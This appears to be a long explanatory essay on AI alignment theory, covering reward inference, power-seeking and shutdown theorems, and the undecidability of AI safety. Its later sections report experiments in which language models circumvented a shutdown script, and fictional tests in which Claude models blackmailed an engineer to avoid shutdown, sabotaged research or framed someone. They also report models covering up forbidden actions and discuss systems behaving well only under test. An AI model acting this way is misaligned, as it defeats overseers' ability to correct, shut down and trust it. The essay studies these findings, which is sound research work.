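
The most common assumption is that people choose nearly optimally. In the usual version, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-term value and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. This lets an observer infer how much someone prefers one thing to another from how often they choose it. The inference fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If a dieter who would rather refuse cake eats it on four days out of five, the observer will infer that the dieter values eating cake more than refusing it, by ln 4/β.

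An observer could apply the assumption only in settings where people seem to choose well, such as when the dieter writes a shopping list after a good meal. But choosing those settings requires a judgement about rationality.

Skalse and Abate examine how wrong a model of behaviour can be before the inferred reward goes wrong too. The assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no error at all, while Boltzmann rationality tolerates some kinds. None of the standard models tolerates even a tiny error in how much the person discounts the future. Suppose that a reward at the next step is worth 0.9 times as much to the person as a reward now, but the observer assumes 0.91. The person doesn't care whether they walk through a certain room, which takes one step. The observer's reward function could include 9,100 for entering the room and −10,000 for leaving it, since by its reckoning these cancel out:

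9,100 − 0.91 × 10,000 = 0.

But at the person's actual rate, the walk is worth 9,100 − 0.9 × 10,000 = 100. An assistant that maximized this reward at the correct rate might send the person through the room again and again. The person's behaviour places no limit on the size of these numbers, so the error could outweigh everything they care about. Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest error about the discount rate or how the environment works can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how often they occur.

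People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares two assumptions about such a person. The weaker assumption is that their average loss from choosing badly shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then find the person's best option by copying their latest choice, but can't reliably learn anything more. If the person settles on thrillers, for example, the observer can't tell whether they find comedies nearly as good or unbearable. The stronger assumption is that the person's choices approach Boltzmann rationality. The person then keeps watching an occasional comedy, so the observer can use how often they do this to infer how much they like comedies compared with thrillers. This assumption gives the observer more information, but it is more likely to be false.

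### Assuming that certain biases are mistakes

Another approach is to specify the mistakes in advance. Companies train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, usually with the same β for every choice. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead had a language model estimate the probability D that each choice reflected a known bias, and set

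β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which a choice starts to lose weight, and k sets how sharply it does so. When β is close to 0, the model of behaviour treats the choice as a coin toss and learns almost nothing from it.

The researchers simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained with a fixed β answered about 1.7 percent of test questions correctly, compared with 67.6 percent under the new method and 42.4 percent without any such training. The method's benefit depended heavily on how well the judge detected each bias. It added over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85 percent of the time, but at most one point for the four where the judge did little better than chance.

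The normative assumption here is the judge's opinions, which presumably come from human writing. Relying on them works well for puzzles with a correct answer. For example, people often think that a woman with a history of activism is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. But a choice about whether to eat cake has no correct answer to check against. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism, and reply that they correct people's choices only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

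It can also be hard to tell whether someone has a bias. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a person who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Suppose one café serves a good meal 80 percent of the time and another 40 percent, but the person mistakes half of all good meals for bad ones, so the rates seem to be 40 and 20 percent. They will behave exactly like an unbiased person in a town where those are the true rates, so an observer who sees only their choices can do no better than guess whether they are biased.

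Serving bad meals on purpose wouldn't help tell these two people apart, since both would recognise the meals as bad, but it does help detect confirmation bias. Someone who is convinced that a café is good may mistake bad meals there for good ones and keep going back, while an unbiased person eventually leaves. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of deliberate failures can tell the two apart as reliably as one likes, if the person starts out confident enough. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening remains open.

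Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to this test, because the observer in the theorem already knows how the person would respond to bad meals. The test works because Biechy and colleagues supply a short list of possible minds, all of which start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way.

### Trusting what people say

An observer could treat what people say they want, as the dieter did in the morning, and the regret they express afterwards as evidence of their values, and treat conflicting actions as mistakes. This rules out the degenerate pairs in a way that most people would accept, but the observer has to assume that people are sincere and know what they want. The assumption is needed because speech is also behaviour, and so part of π. The greedy planner fits the dieter's announcement as well as it fits eating the cake, with a reward function that gives a point for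 each.

Neither assumption is always true. For example, someone may announce a diet because colleagues expect it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. What people say they value can therefore depend on which argument they heard last, and a machine that relied on their statements could influence what they say.

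### Looking inside

Two agents can arrive at the same policy in different ways. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls his bet, which is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. She may want the money and be going by the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence to mean that he has the cards.

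If Alice were a program, her code could settle the question. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But the code helps only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance, and brains have no such labels. In a comment to Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of the brain wouldn't be enough without a further rule for inferring beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

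### Learning from known rewards

If researchers already know what people are trying to do in some tasks, they can learn how goals show up in behaviour and apply this to other tasks. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept Armstrong and Mindermann's result and take this approach in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, to predict rewards from behaviour without a model of the planner. With enough data, the method becomes as accurate as the behaviour allows, even if people are very bad at the task or only gesture at what they want. It performed well on simulated robot tasks.

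This comes close to the seemingly difficult experiment of giving people new values and watching how the same planner acts on them. The normative assumption is now in the labels. A task such as moving a robot arm to a target is easy to label, but nobody has a data set of people's lives labelled with what they truly valued. The method also requires people to behave the same way in training and in use. If someone tempted by cake makes different mistakes from someone steering a robot arm, examples of one are little help in understanding the other.

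### What a correct pair leaves out

Even an assistant that had found the true pair of planner and reward would need further guidance. If the dieter's planner is imperfect, the assistant would best serve the dieter's own reward by taking over. It might lock the kitchen or, if it could, alter the dieter's brain so that cake was no longer tempting. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding someone as putting them in a situation where their policy leads to high regret. By this definition, an assistant that could remove a person's weaknesses but doesn't is also overriding that person. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their framework doesn't capture self-determination. Designers would have to add an assumption about how far a machine may go in correcting people, or make it defer to them.

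## Replacing the utility maximizer with a policy or a disposition

Dividing an agent into a planner and a reward function is a modelling choice. Many impossibility results start from an agent that maximizes a utility function. To avoid such a result, a theorist can instead describe the agent by its policy or by its dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in certain ways. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat the thing, but it also has a disposition to obey. Training might similarly make a machine stop when asked, whatever else it is inclined to do.

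### Why an agent need not be a maximizer

According to the coherence argument, capable agents will act like expected utility maximizers. The argument fails for agents that have gaps in their preferences but plan well. It also fails for agents that follow absolute rules and so violate the axiom of continuity. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C will give up B for a gamble between A and C once the risk of C is small enough.

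Suppose a delivery robot has a rule against risking anyone's life. It would rather arrive a minute early than on time, but it won't accept even a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing someone to save the minute. It gives up the minute whether the risk is tiny or large, which may look foolish. This violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, but decision theorists have no series of trades (a "money pump") that turns such a violation into a guaranteed loss.

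Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales's challenges to representing artificial agents as goal maximizers, and adds that even a maximizer may have many goals. A goal of respecting what people want, for example, can outweigh the agent's reasons for staying switched on. So showing that survival would help with one of the agent's goals isn't enough to show that the agent would try to stay on.

### Every policy maximizes something

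A critic can reply that an agent described by a policy is still a utility maximizer. As *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out, expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if it applies to whole trajectories. Take any policy π that picks one action in each situation, and give each trajectory h the utility

u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π picks, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

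An agent that follows π is certain to get a utility of 1, the highest possible, and any chance of departing from π lowers the average. So π maximizes expected utility in any environment, whatever the agent believes about it. If π sometimes chooses at random, the utility function can assign 1 to every trajectory made up of actions that π might take. Then π is still optimal, but so is any policy that chooses among the same actions with different probabilities.

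Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner has a reward function that gives a point for whatever the person does. Such a function fits an agent that always resists shutdown, one that never does, and one that spins in circles equally well. Knowing that an agent maximizes some utility function of this kind therefore rules out no behaviour. Nobody can write the function down without already knowing the policy, so it doesn't help predict the policy.

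The construction also doesn't bring back the contradiction in the toy case, where the policy was to stop if someone presses the button and otherwise to find as many facts as possible.

| What happens | Utility |
|---|---|
| Someone presses the button and the agent stops | 1 |
| Nobody presses it and the agent finds five facts out of five | 1 |
| Nobody presses it and the agent finds four facts out of four | 1 |
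| Nobody presses it and the agent finds four facts out of five | 0 |
| The agent blocks the button and finds five facts out of five | 0 |

These preferences are complete and transitive. The toy case treated every long trajectory with four facts as the same option, but here such a trajectory's value depends on how many facts there were to find. The agent also has no reason to tamper with the button, because it gets 1 for sticking to the policy whether or not someone presses the button. It violates the condition in Thornley's First Theorem that the agent be indifferent to its own attempts to manipulate the button.

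To apply the theorem, a critic has to restrict what the utility function can depend on. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) does this by assigning utilities to final outcomes and requiring one function to explain the agent's choices in every decision problem. Suppose an agent always accepts an apple as a gift but always goes without rather than steal one. If the only outcomes are having an apple and not having one, no utility function fits this behaviour. A function does fit if the outcomes include how the agent got the apple, but the more detail they include, the less the theory predicts. So whether an agent is a maximizer in a sense that matters depends on whether it cares mainly about results or also about how it gets them.

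### Proving the result again without optimality

Replacing the model also doesn't avoid the problem if someone can prove a similar result for the new model. Alexander Turner and other researchers have done this in stages for the claim that agents tend to seek power, which includes avoiding shutdown.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, started with agents that act optimally. They defined an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there, averaged across many reward functions. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets an average of 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets 2/3 in the long run, so it has more power.

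Turner and colleagues' proof swaps rewards between states. If a reward function makes it optimal to enter a state with few options, exchanging some of its rewards usually produces another function that makes it optimal to enter a state with more options. Functions that favor more options are therefore at least as common. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so if an agent maximizes its long-run average reward and has several other places to settle, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Here "most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't pick rewards at random, but think it may be hard to specify a reward function that avoids the problem.

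*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal, because real agents rarely are. A game of Pac-Man, for example, might end in three ways: a ghost kills the player, the player gets a cherry, or the player gets an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. A maximizer chooses death in the two cases where death has utility 10, and survives in the other four. An agent that always picks the worst outcome also dies in two cases and survives in four, so the tendency to survive may not depend on maximization.

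Turner and Tadepalli show that an agent's tendency to choose survival over death depends on whether changing its settings can redirect its choice, a property they call retargetability. The settings could be a utility function, or a number from 1 to 6, where the agent chooses death only if the number is 1. Suppose each setting that leads to death can be rearranged into n different settings that lead to survival, and no two death settings share any of these. Then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

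The theorem doesn't cover agents that Turner and Tadepalli call stubborn, which choose death whatever their settings. An agent with a fixed disposition to accept shutdown seems to be stubborn in this sense. But for trained agents, retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. If a different reward would have produced a different policy, describing the finished agent as a policy doesn't take it outside the theorem.

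Developers want training methods that work for many tasks, and such methods are likely to be retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli compare two learning algorithms on Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult video game. DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of reward can direct it to anything outside. Go-Explore explores much better, so designers can direct it to many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

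The result also depends on what the settings control. The player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves. Suppose only climbing down the ladder avoids death. If the settings determine which final outcome the agent brings about, it will usually climb down, because most outcomes require staying alive. If they determine only which first move it favours, it will usually make one of the other four moves and die. The worrying version of the theorem therefore need not apply to an agent governed by rules about its own actions. Turner and Tadepalli accept this, but think such an agent would be less useful. A designer could try to build an agent that pursues outcomes only within certain rules, but the rules would then need to hold in situations that never came up in training.

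### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider those new situations in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns a goal in training, represented as a reward function, and that it behaves optimally for that goal during training. Many goals usually meet this condition. In a game called CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end fit the training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

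In their theorem, the agent arrives in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. It can't get from there to any state it visited in training, so the training rewards give no information about how much it values the states ahead. Let t be its reward for shutdown, which it receives once. Let r be its reward for some other state that it can keep returning to, and V the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits counting for less. All rewards are zero or more, and the agent is patient enough that V is greater than 1.

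1. Suppose the agent's goal makes shutdown the best choice. Then t is at least rV, so, leaving ties aside, t > r.
2. Swap the two rewards, so that shutdown is worth r and each visit to the other state is worth t.
3. Returning to that state is now worth tV, which is more than t and therefore more than r. Shutdown is no longer the best choice.
4. The swap changes no reward in any state from training, so the new goal fits the training as well as the old one.

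For example, let t = 10, r = 1 and V = 5. Before the swap, shutdown is worth 10 and carrying on is worth 5. Afterwards, shutdown is worth 1 and carrying on is worth 50.

If there are n states the agent can keep returning to, each goal that favours shutdown has n corresponding goals that favour avoiding it. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90 percent if n = 9. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent will probably avoid shutdown, assuming that its goal is drawn at random from those that fit the training data.

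*The Veto Variable* (2026) comments that this still requires an idealization, but about training rather than optimality. Krakovna and Kramar's first stated assumption is that the agent learns a goal, which someone who describes agents by their dispositions can reject. Turner himself has argued that rewards modify a network during training but don't necessarily become what it pursues.

### Are all the goals equally likely?

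Thorstad argues against the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits it. Suppose you come across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. Adding more options would hardly change the chance that you walk away, because you have learned not to steal or be cruel. Under the equal-likelihood assumption, an artificial agent would have learned nothing relevant unless its training had included this exact situation. Thorstad argues that current systems learn general features such as theft, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

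Even without goals, the assumption proves too much, because it implies that agents generalize much worse than capable agents evidently do. Suppose every policy that matches the agent's behaviour in training is equally likely, and a new state offers shutdown and nine other actions. The agent then has a 90 percent chance of not shutting down, but only a 10 percent chance of taking any particular useful action, so it would be very bad at its job in unfamiliar states.

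Thorstad is right that the theorem gives little reason to expect a trained agent to resist shutdown, but training may still produce the wrong disposition. The CoinRun agent learned a goal that was wrong but not random, probably because running to the end is simpler than getting the coin. What an agent does in a new situation depends on which patterns its training favours, and researchers can only find that out by experiment.

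### Whether trained dispositions carry over

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. These models had dispositions both to stop when asked and to finish the task, and the wording of the request helped determine which prevailed.

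*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied more serious misbehaviour in Anthropic's Claude models. In fictional tests, older models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included ethical reasoning about why the AI refused, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and it fell to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data.

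A very different set of examples, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, achieved the same improvement with a twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on them also did better on a broad audit of its behaviour, whereas training on situations close to the test had improved the test score without a matching improvement elsewhere. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of how it should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent.

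Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures came from gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, without the tools an agent uses to act. In unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on patterns from its earlier training on text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's principles reduced blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such training persisted through further reinforcement learning.

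These results count against both the equal-likelihood assumption and the hope that good behaviour in chats will automatically extend to everything else. The researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports further success with ten known problems, including deception and flattery. AI agents devised training methods that also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But public benchmarks already existed for these problems, so the researchers knew what to look for.

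Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less encouraging account from inside Anthropic. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to tell whether a model that behaves well in a test does so for reasons that would also apply outside it. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

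## Restricting the domain, and the case against building advanced AI

Tests show how a system behaves only in the situations the testers thought of. A program that could read a system's code and determine whether it would ever cause harm would be much more reassuring. Work by Alan Turing in the 1930s implies that no program can do this for every system, and some writers treat that limit as a reason not to build advanced AI. Others restrict the domain and try to verify only systems designed to be verifiable.

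### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually halt or run forever on a given input. Turing proved that no program can solve it in every case.

Suppose a program H could always correctly predict whether a given program halts on a given input. Then someone could write a program D that reads another program's code and uses H to predict whether that program halts when it runs on its own code. D runs forever if H predicts halting, and halts otherwise. When D runs on its own code, H's prediction is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

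In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost any question about what programs do. Rice's theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend only on what a program outputs for each input, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, it is undecidable in general whether a program ever outputs an insult. The theorem doesn't cover the length of a program's code, which isn't a semantic property and can be checked by counting lines.

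### A checker for every superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to machines far more intelligent than any human. They imagine a checker, Harm(R, D), that determines whether a program R will harm people when it runs on data D about the state of the world. A control system would block R if the checker outputs yes and let it run otherwise.

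To prove that no such checker exists, they describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and input I and does two things:

1. It runs T on I, in isolation from the outside world.
2. It then harms people.

HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T halts on I. A perfect harm checker could therefore be used on HaltHarm to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people.

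The proof requires a checker that always answers, never makes a mistake and lets every harmless program run. It fails without the last requirement. A cautious checker could block every program that it can't prove harmless, including HaltHarm for every choice of T. If T never halts, blocking HaltHarm is a false alarm, but nothing useful is lost because the program would have run forever without doing anything useful. It matters how many useful systems a cautious checker would also block, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

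Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their result rules out only a single algorithm that works in all cases, and that a checker with a small error rate might be good enough. They compare the problem to finding busy beavers, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. No algorithm can identify these for every size. When their paper appeared, mathematicians had found the busy beavers only for machines with up to four internal states, and no one had managed to prove that about 40 five-state machines run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem is undecidable. Larger machines will need new methods.

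### Building systems that can be verified

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, agree that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems, and conclude that designers should instead start with components they have proved to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This still allows infinitely many systems.

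Melo and colleagues also want every system to be guaranteed to halt. An ordinary neural network is, because it performs a fixed amount of computation. If its input is L bits long, one could run it on all 2^L inputs and have a "judge" function approve or reject each output. This makes safety decidable but not practical to check. A 40-character message is 320 bits long, so there are about 10^96 possible messages. Running the judge while the system is in use and replacing each rejected output with a harmless default takes much less computation.

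Melo and colleagues also write that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable, but that is true only if the size of the inputs is limited too. For any Turing machine T and input I, we can write a program that takes a number n and runs T on I for n steps. The program then outputs something harmful if T has halted, and something harmless otherwise. This program halts on every input, but its output is harmful for some n exactly when T halts on I. A checker that could decide whether any such program is ever harmful would therefore again solve the halting problem.

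Agents create another difficulty. A language model may stop after a fixed number of words, but an agent can call the model again and again, with no guarantee that the whole process ends. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a certain number of steps. Another suggestion is to give the agent the utility function

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is the safer option, because the utility function only gives the agent an incentive to stop. It guarantees halting only if the agent really maximizes U.

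Melo and colleagues admit that a system whose safety is decidable may still be unsafe, and that the main difficulty is defining the judge. A judge that examines one output at a time could also miss harm that builds up gradually, such as someone emptying a bank account through many small transfers that each look normal.

### What the restriction excludes

The restriction rules out agents that run indefinitely, accept inputs of any length or rewrite themselves without limit. In practice it also excludes today's large language models, since developers train them first and study their behaviour afterwards.

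Alfonseca and colleagues think that restricting the domain gives up too much. Engineers have used formal verification for tasks such as train scheduling, but their paper argues that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need to run arbitrary programs and take in the state of the world. This doesn't show that such a machine would be unverifiable. A program that runs other programs but has no instruction for writing to disk will never write to disk, whatever code it runs. Harm is harder to rule out, because designers can't prevent it by leaving out a single instruction. For example, a system that can only print text could still print directions for making a weapon.

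Gumbau Mezquita has another objection to Melo and colleagues' proposal, which is that one can check a fixed finite machine exhaustively, but a self-modifying system may turn into another machine, so the guarantee would have to cover all finite machines. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. His proof again uses the halting problem. For any program, one can write a sentence that describes its run and is true in some finite structure exactly when the program halts.

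Designers don't need a guarantee about all finite machines. If they limit a system's memory, only finitely many machines remain, though far too many to check one by one. They can also have the system reject any change to itself that it can't prove safe, as a tiling agent can. The system must then do without every improvement that nobody can verify, while a competitor's system might adopt some of them.

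### From "no general method" to "too dangerous to build"

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He thinks people can at best make it safer, and that this isn't enough when humanity's survival is at stake. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that a tic-tac-toe program can be fully verified. He also puts the burden of proof on the optimists. Computer scientists usually check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in solving it, and he finds no proof that the control problem can be solved even in principle.

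When someone uses undecidability as an argument against building advanced AI, the reasoning has to go roughly like this:

1. No method can determine, for every AI system, whether it is safe.
2. So no method can determine whether the system that a company plans to build is safe.
3. So nobody can guarantee that this system is safe.
4. So it is too dangerous to build.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first, as the tic-tac-toe program shows. For any one system, either a program that always prints "safe" or a program that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. The difficulty is knowing which, and Rice's theorem doesn't imply that people can't find out. The second claim requires showing that the systems worth building are among those that resist proof. That may well be true of large neural networks today, given their size and the vagueness of "harm", but it would be a fact about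 present engineering that computability theory doesn't establish.

The step from the third claim to the fourth needs an estimate of the risk, because Rice's theorem applies to spreadsheets as much as to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues say that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off events that end in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They add that the same confidence might be misplaced with a superintelligence.

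Yampolskiy answers that where humanity's existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". But a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is much better than one in ten. A more persuasive argument is that small risks add up. If advanced AI carried a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a thousand years would be 63 percent. This argument is serious, but the 0.1 percent figure has to come from evidence about AI systems and the people who run them.

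Brcic and Yampolskiy are more cautious in their survey. They conclude that results such as Rice's theorem rule out 100 percent guarantees, and they list the uncontrollability of AI as proven only "under degenerate conditions". Yampolskiy also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that anyone who declares friendly AI impossible is making a claim about every possible mind design, which a single counterexample would refute.

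People can favour slowing AI development without relying on any of these theorems. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, for instance, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Such measures make sense only if people can tell that some systems are riskier than others.

### Five claimed impossibilities

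Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further than Yampolskiy and calls perfect safety through machine learning logically impossible. The paper starts from what it calls the Enumeration Paradox. People use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for behaving well, but Yao thinks that teaching a machine those rules takes examples that only someone with the full list could provide. Five further arguments are meant to confirm this:

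- Geometric: safe systems make up a vanishingly small part of all possible systems, so training will miss them.
- Computational: checking whether a system is safe is too hard.
- Statistical: learning to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster takes at least a million or so real-world samples.
- Information-theoretic: the rules of safe behaviour contain more information than any feasible network can store.
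- Dynamic: training that makes a system more capable generally makes it less safe.

Machine learning is useful because systems often generalize to cases outside their training data, whereas the paradox assumes that a machine can't learn a rule without examples of every kind of case. Systems don't generalize perfectly, so the paradox is at most an argument against perfect safety.

Yao's computational argument is the most rigorous of the five. Any logical formula with m variables can be turned into a system that acts safely on an input if the formula is true for it and unsafely if it is false. The system is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for all 2^m inputs. Determining this is coNP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem to have none.

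Perfect safety is a very strict standard, so Yao extends the result to systems that rarely fail. The proof covers only failure rates below 2^−m. Yao writes that the standard of one failure in a billion falls within this hard region for any sufficiently complex system, but the region shrinks as systems become more complex. At m = 30 it includes only rates below about one in a billion, and at m = 100 only rates below about one in 10^30. A tester can also estimate the failure rate by sampling inputs at random. If three billion samples produce no failure, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a billion, however complex the system is.

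Sampling assumes that the test inputs resemble the ones the system will meet in use. Yao points out that a capable system might behave well in tests and then seek out the rare cases where safeguards fail. This is a good reason not to rely on sampling alone, but it is a claim about how AI systems will behave, and the theorem doesn't support it.

The remaining arguments are much weaker. Engineers can prepare for rare disasters before they happen, just as pilots practise engine failures in a simulator. Yao doesn't estimate how much information the rules of safety contain or how much a network can hold. The argument for the dynamic claim is that capability comes from learning broad patterns, while safety depends on sharp exceptions. Some safety doesn't depend on such exceptions, since a system that understands requests better is also less likely to do damage by misunderstanding them.

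Yao concludes that developers must limit AI to what people can verify, accept risks that nobody can rule out, or invent systems that are safe by construction. The last option is close to what Melo and colleagues recommend. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety through machine learning is logically impossible, unless the new systems don't use machine learning.

To show how serious the second option is, Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second with an error rate of one in a billion would cause about 31 catastrophes a year. But Yao defines an error as any output that does some harm and a catastrophe as harm above a critical level, so the calculation gives about 31 errors a year and doesn't show how many of them would be catastrophes.

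### Do safe systems have measure zero?

The geometric argument is the most striking, because it suggests that developers could search forever without finding a safe system. Yao claims that the safe settings of a neural network's parameters form a set of measure zero, even when "safe" allows for small disturbances. Such a set takes up no volume, or no area in two dimensions. For example, a line drawn on a square has zero area, so a dart thrown at random has no chance of landing exactly on it.

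The proof defines a safety margin M(w) for each setting w of the parameters, and counts a setting as safe if its margin is at least ε. It then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the safe settings took up some volume. Then there would be a safe setting w₀ such that safe settings fill almost all of any small enough ball around it.
2. Some small change to the parameters lowers the margin.
3. So every ball around w₀, however small, contains a setting with a margin below ε, which contradicts the first step.

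The third step is wrong. Yao notes that the margin changes continuously with the parameters, so if it is well above ε at w₀, it stays above ε nearby. Suppose ε is 1, the margin at w₀ is 1.5, and moving the parameters by a distance d changes the margin by at most 10d. Then every setting within 0.05 of w₀ is safe. These settings form a ball, which has positive volume, so in this case the safe set doesn't have measure zero.

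Even if every ball contained an unsafe setting, that wouldn't contradict the first step. Every interval on the number line contains fractions, yet the fractions take up none of its length.

Another theorem is meant to extend results about perfect safety to systems with a small error rate. Its proof treats the systems that meet a looser standard as a subset of those that meet a stricter one, but the stricter group is the subset. For example, a system that fails 1 percent of the time meets a limit of 1 percent but not one of 0.1 percent.

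Yao's own experiment also counts against the claim. Of 50,000 simple systems generated at random, 186 (0.372 percent) had a probability of harm below 1 percent. If safe systems had measure zero, a random sample would almost certainly contain none. At the observed rate, finding one would take about 270 random tries on average.

Developers don't choose systems at random. Training moves a network towards settings that score well, much as a marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom, or close enough, even though the bottom is a single point with no area. Yao argues that a typical path would miss a thin enough set, but a training path isn't typical if its designers have aimed it at that set. Designers may still choose the wrong target, which is a better reason for concern than the target's size.

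Yao also counts possible behaviours. With ten yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, there are 2^1024 possible rules, or about 10^308. If only one of them is safe, safe rules are extremely rare, but that alone doesn't make one hard to write. Only one of the rules correctly determines whether a ten-digit binary number is even, and any programmer can write it.

### Hardness results can lose their premises

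Rice's theorem doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, whereas claims about how long verification must take usually do. One of the main conjectures those claims rely on turned out to be false in 2026.

Yao's computational result rules out a fast method only if P ≠ NP. This is the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly, where "quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Yao also claims that the computation needed for verification grows exponentially, which requires a stronger assumption, usually the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them.

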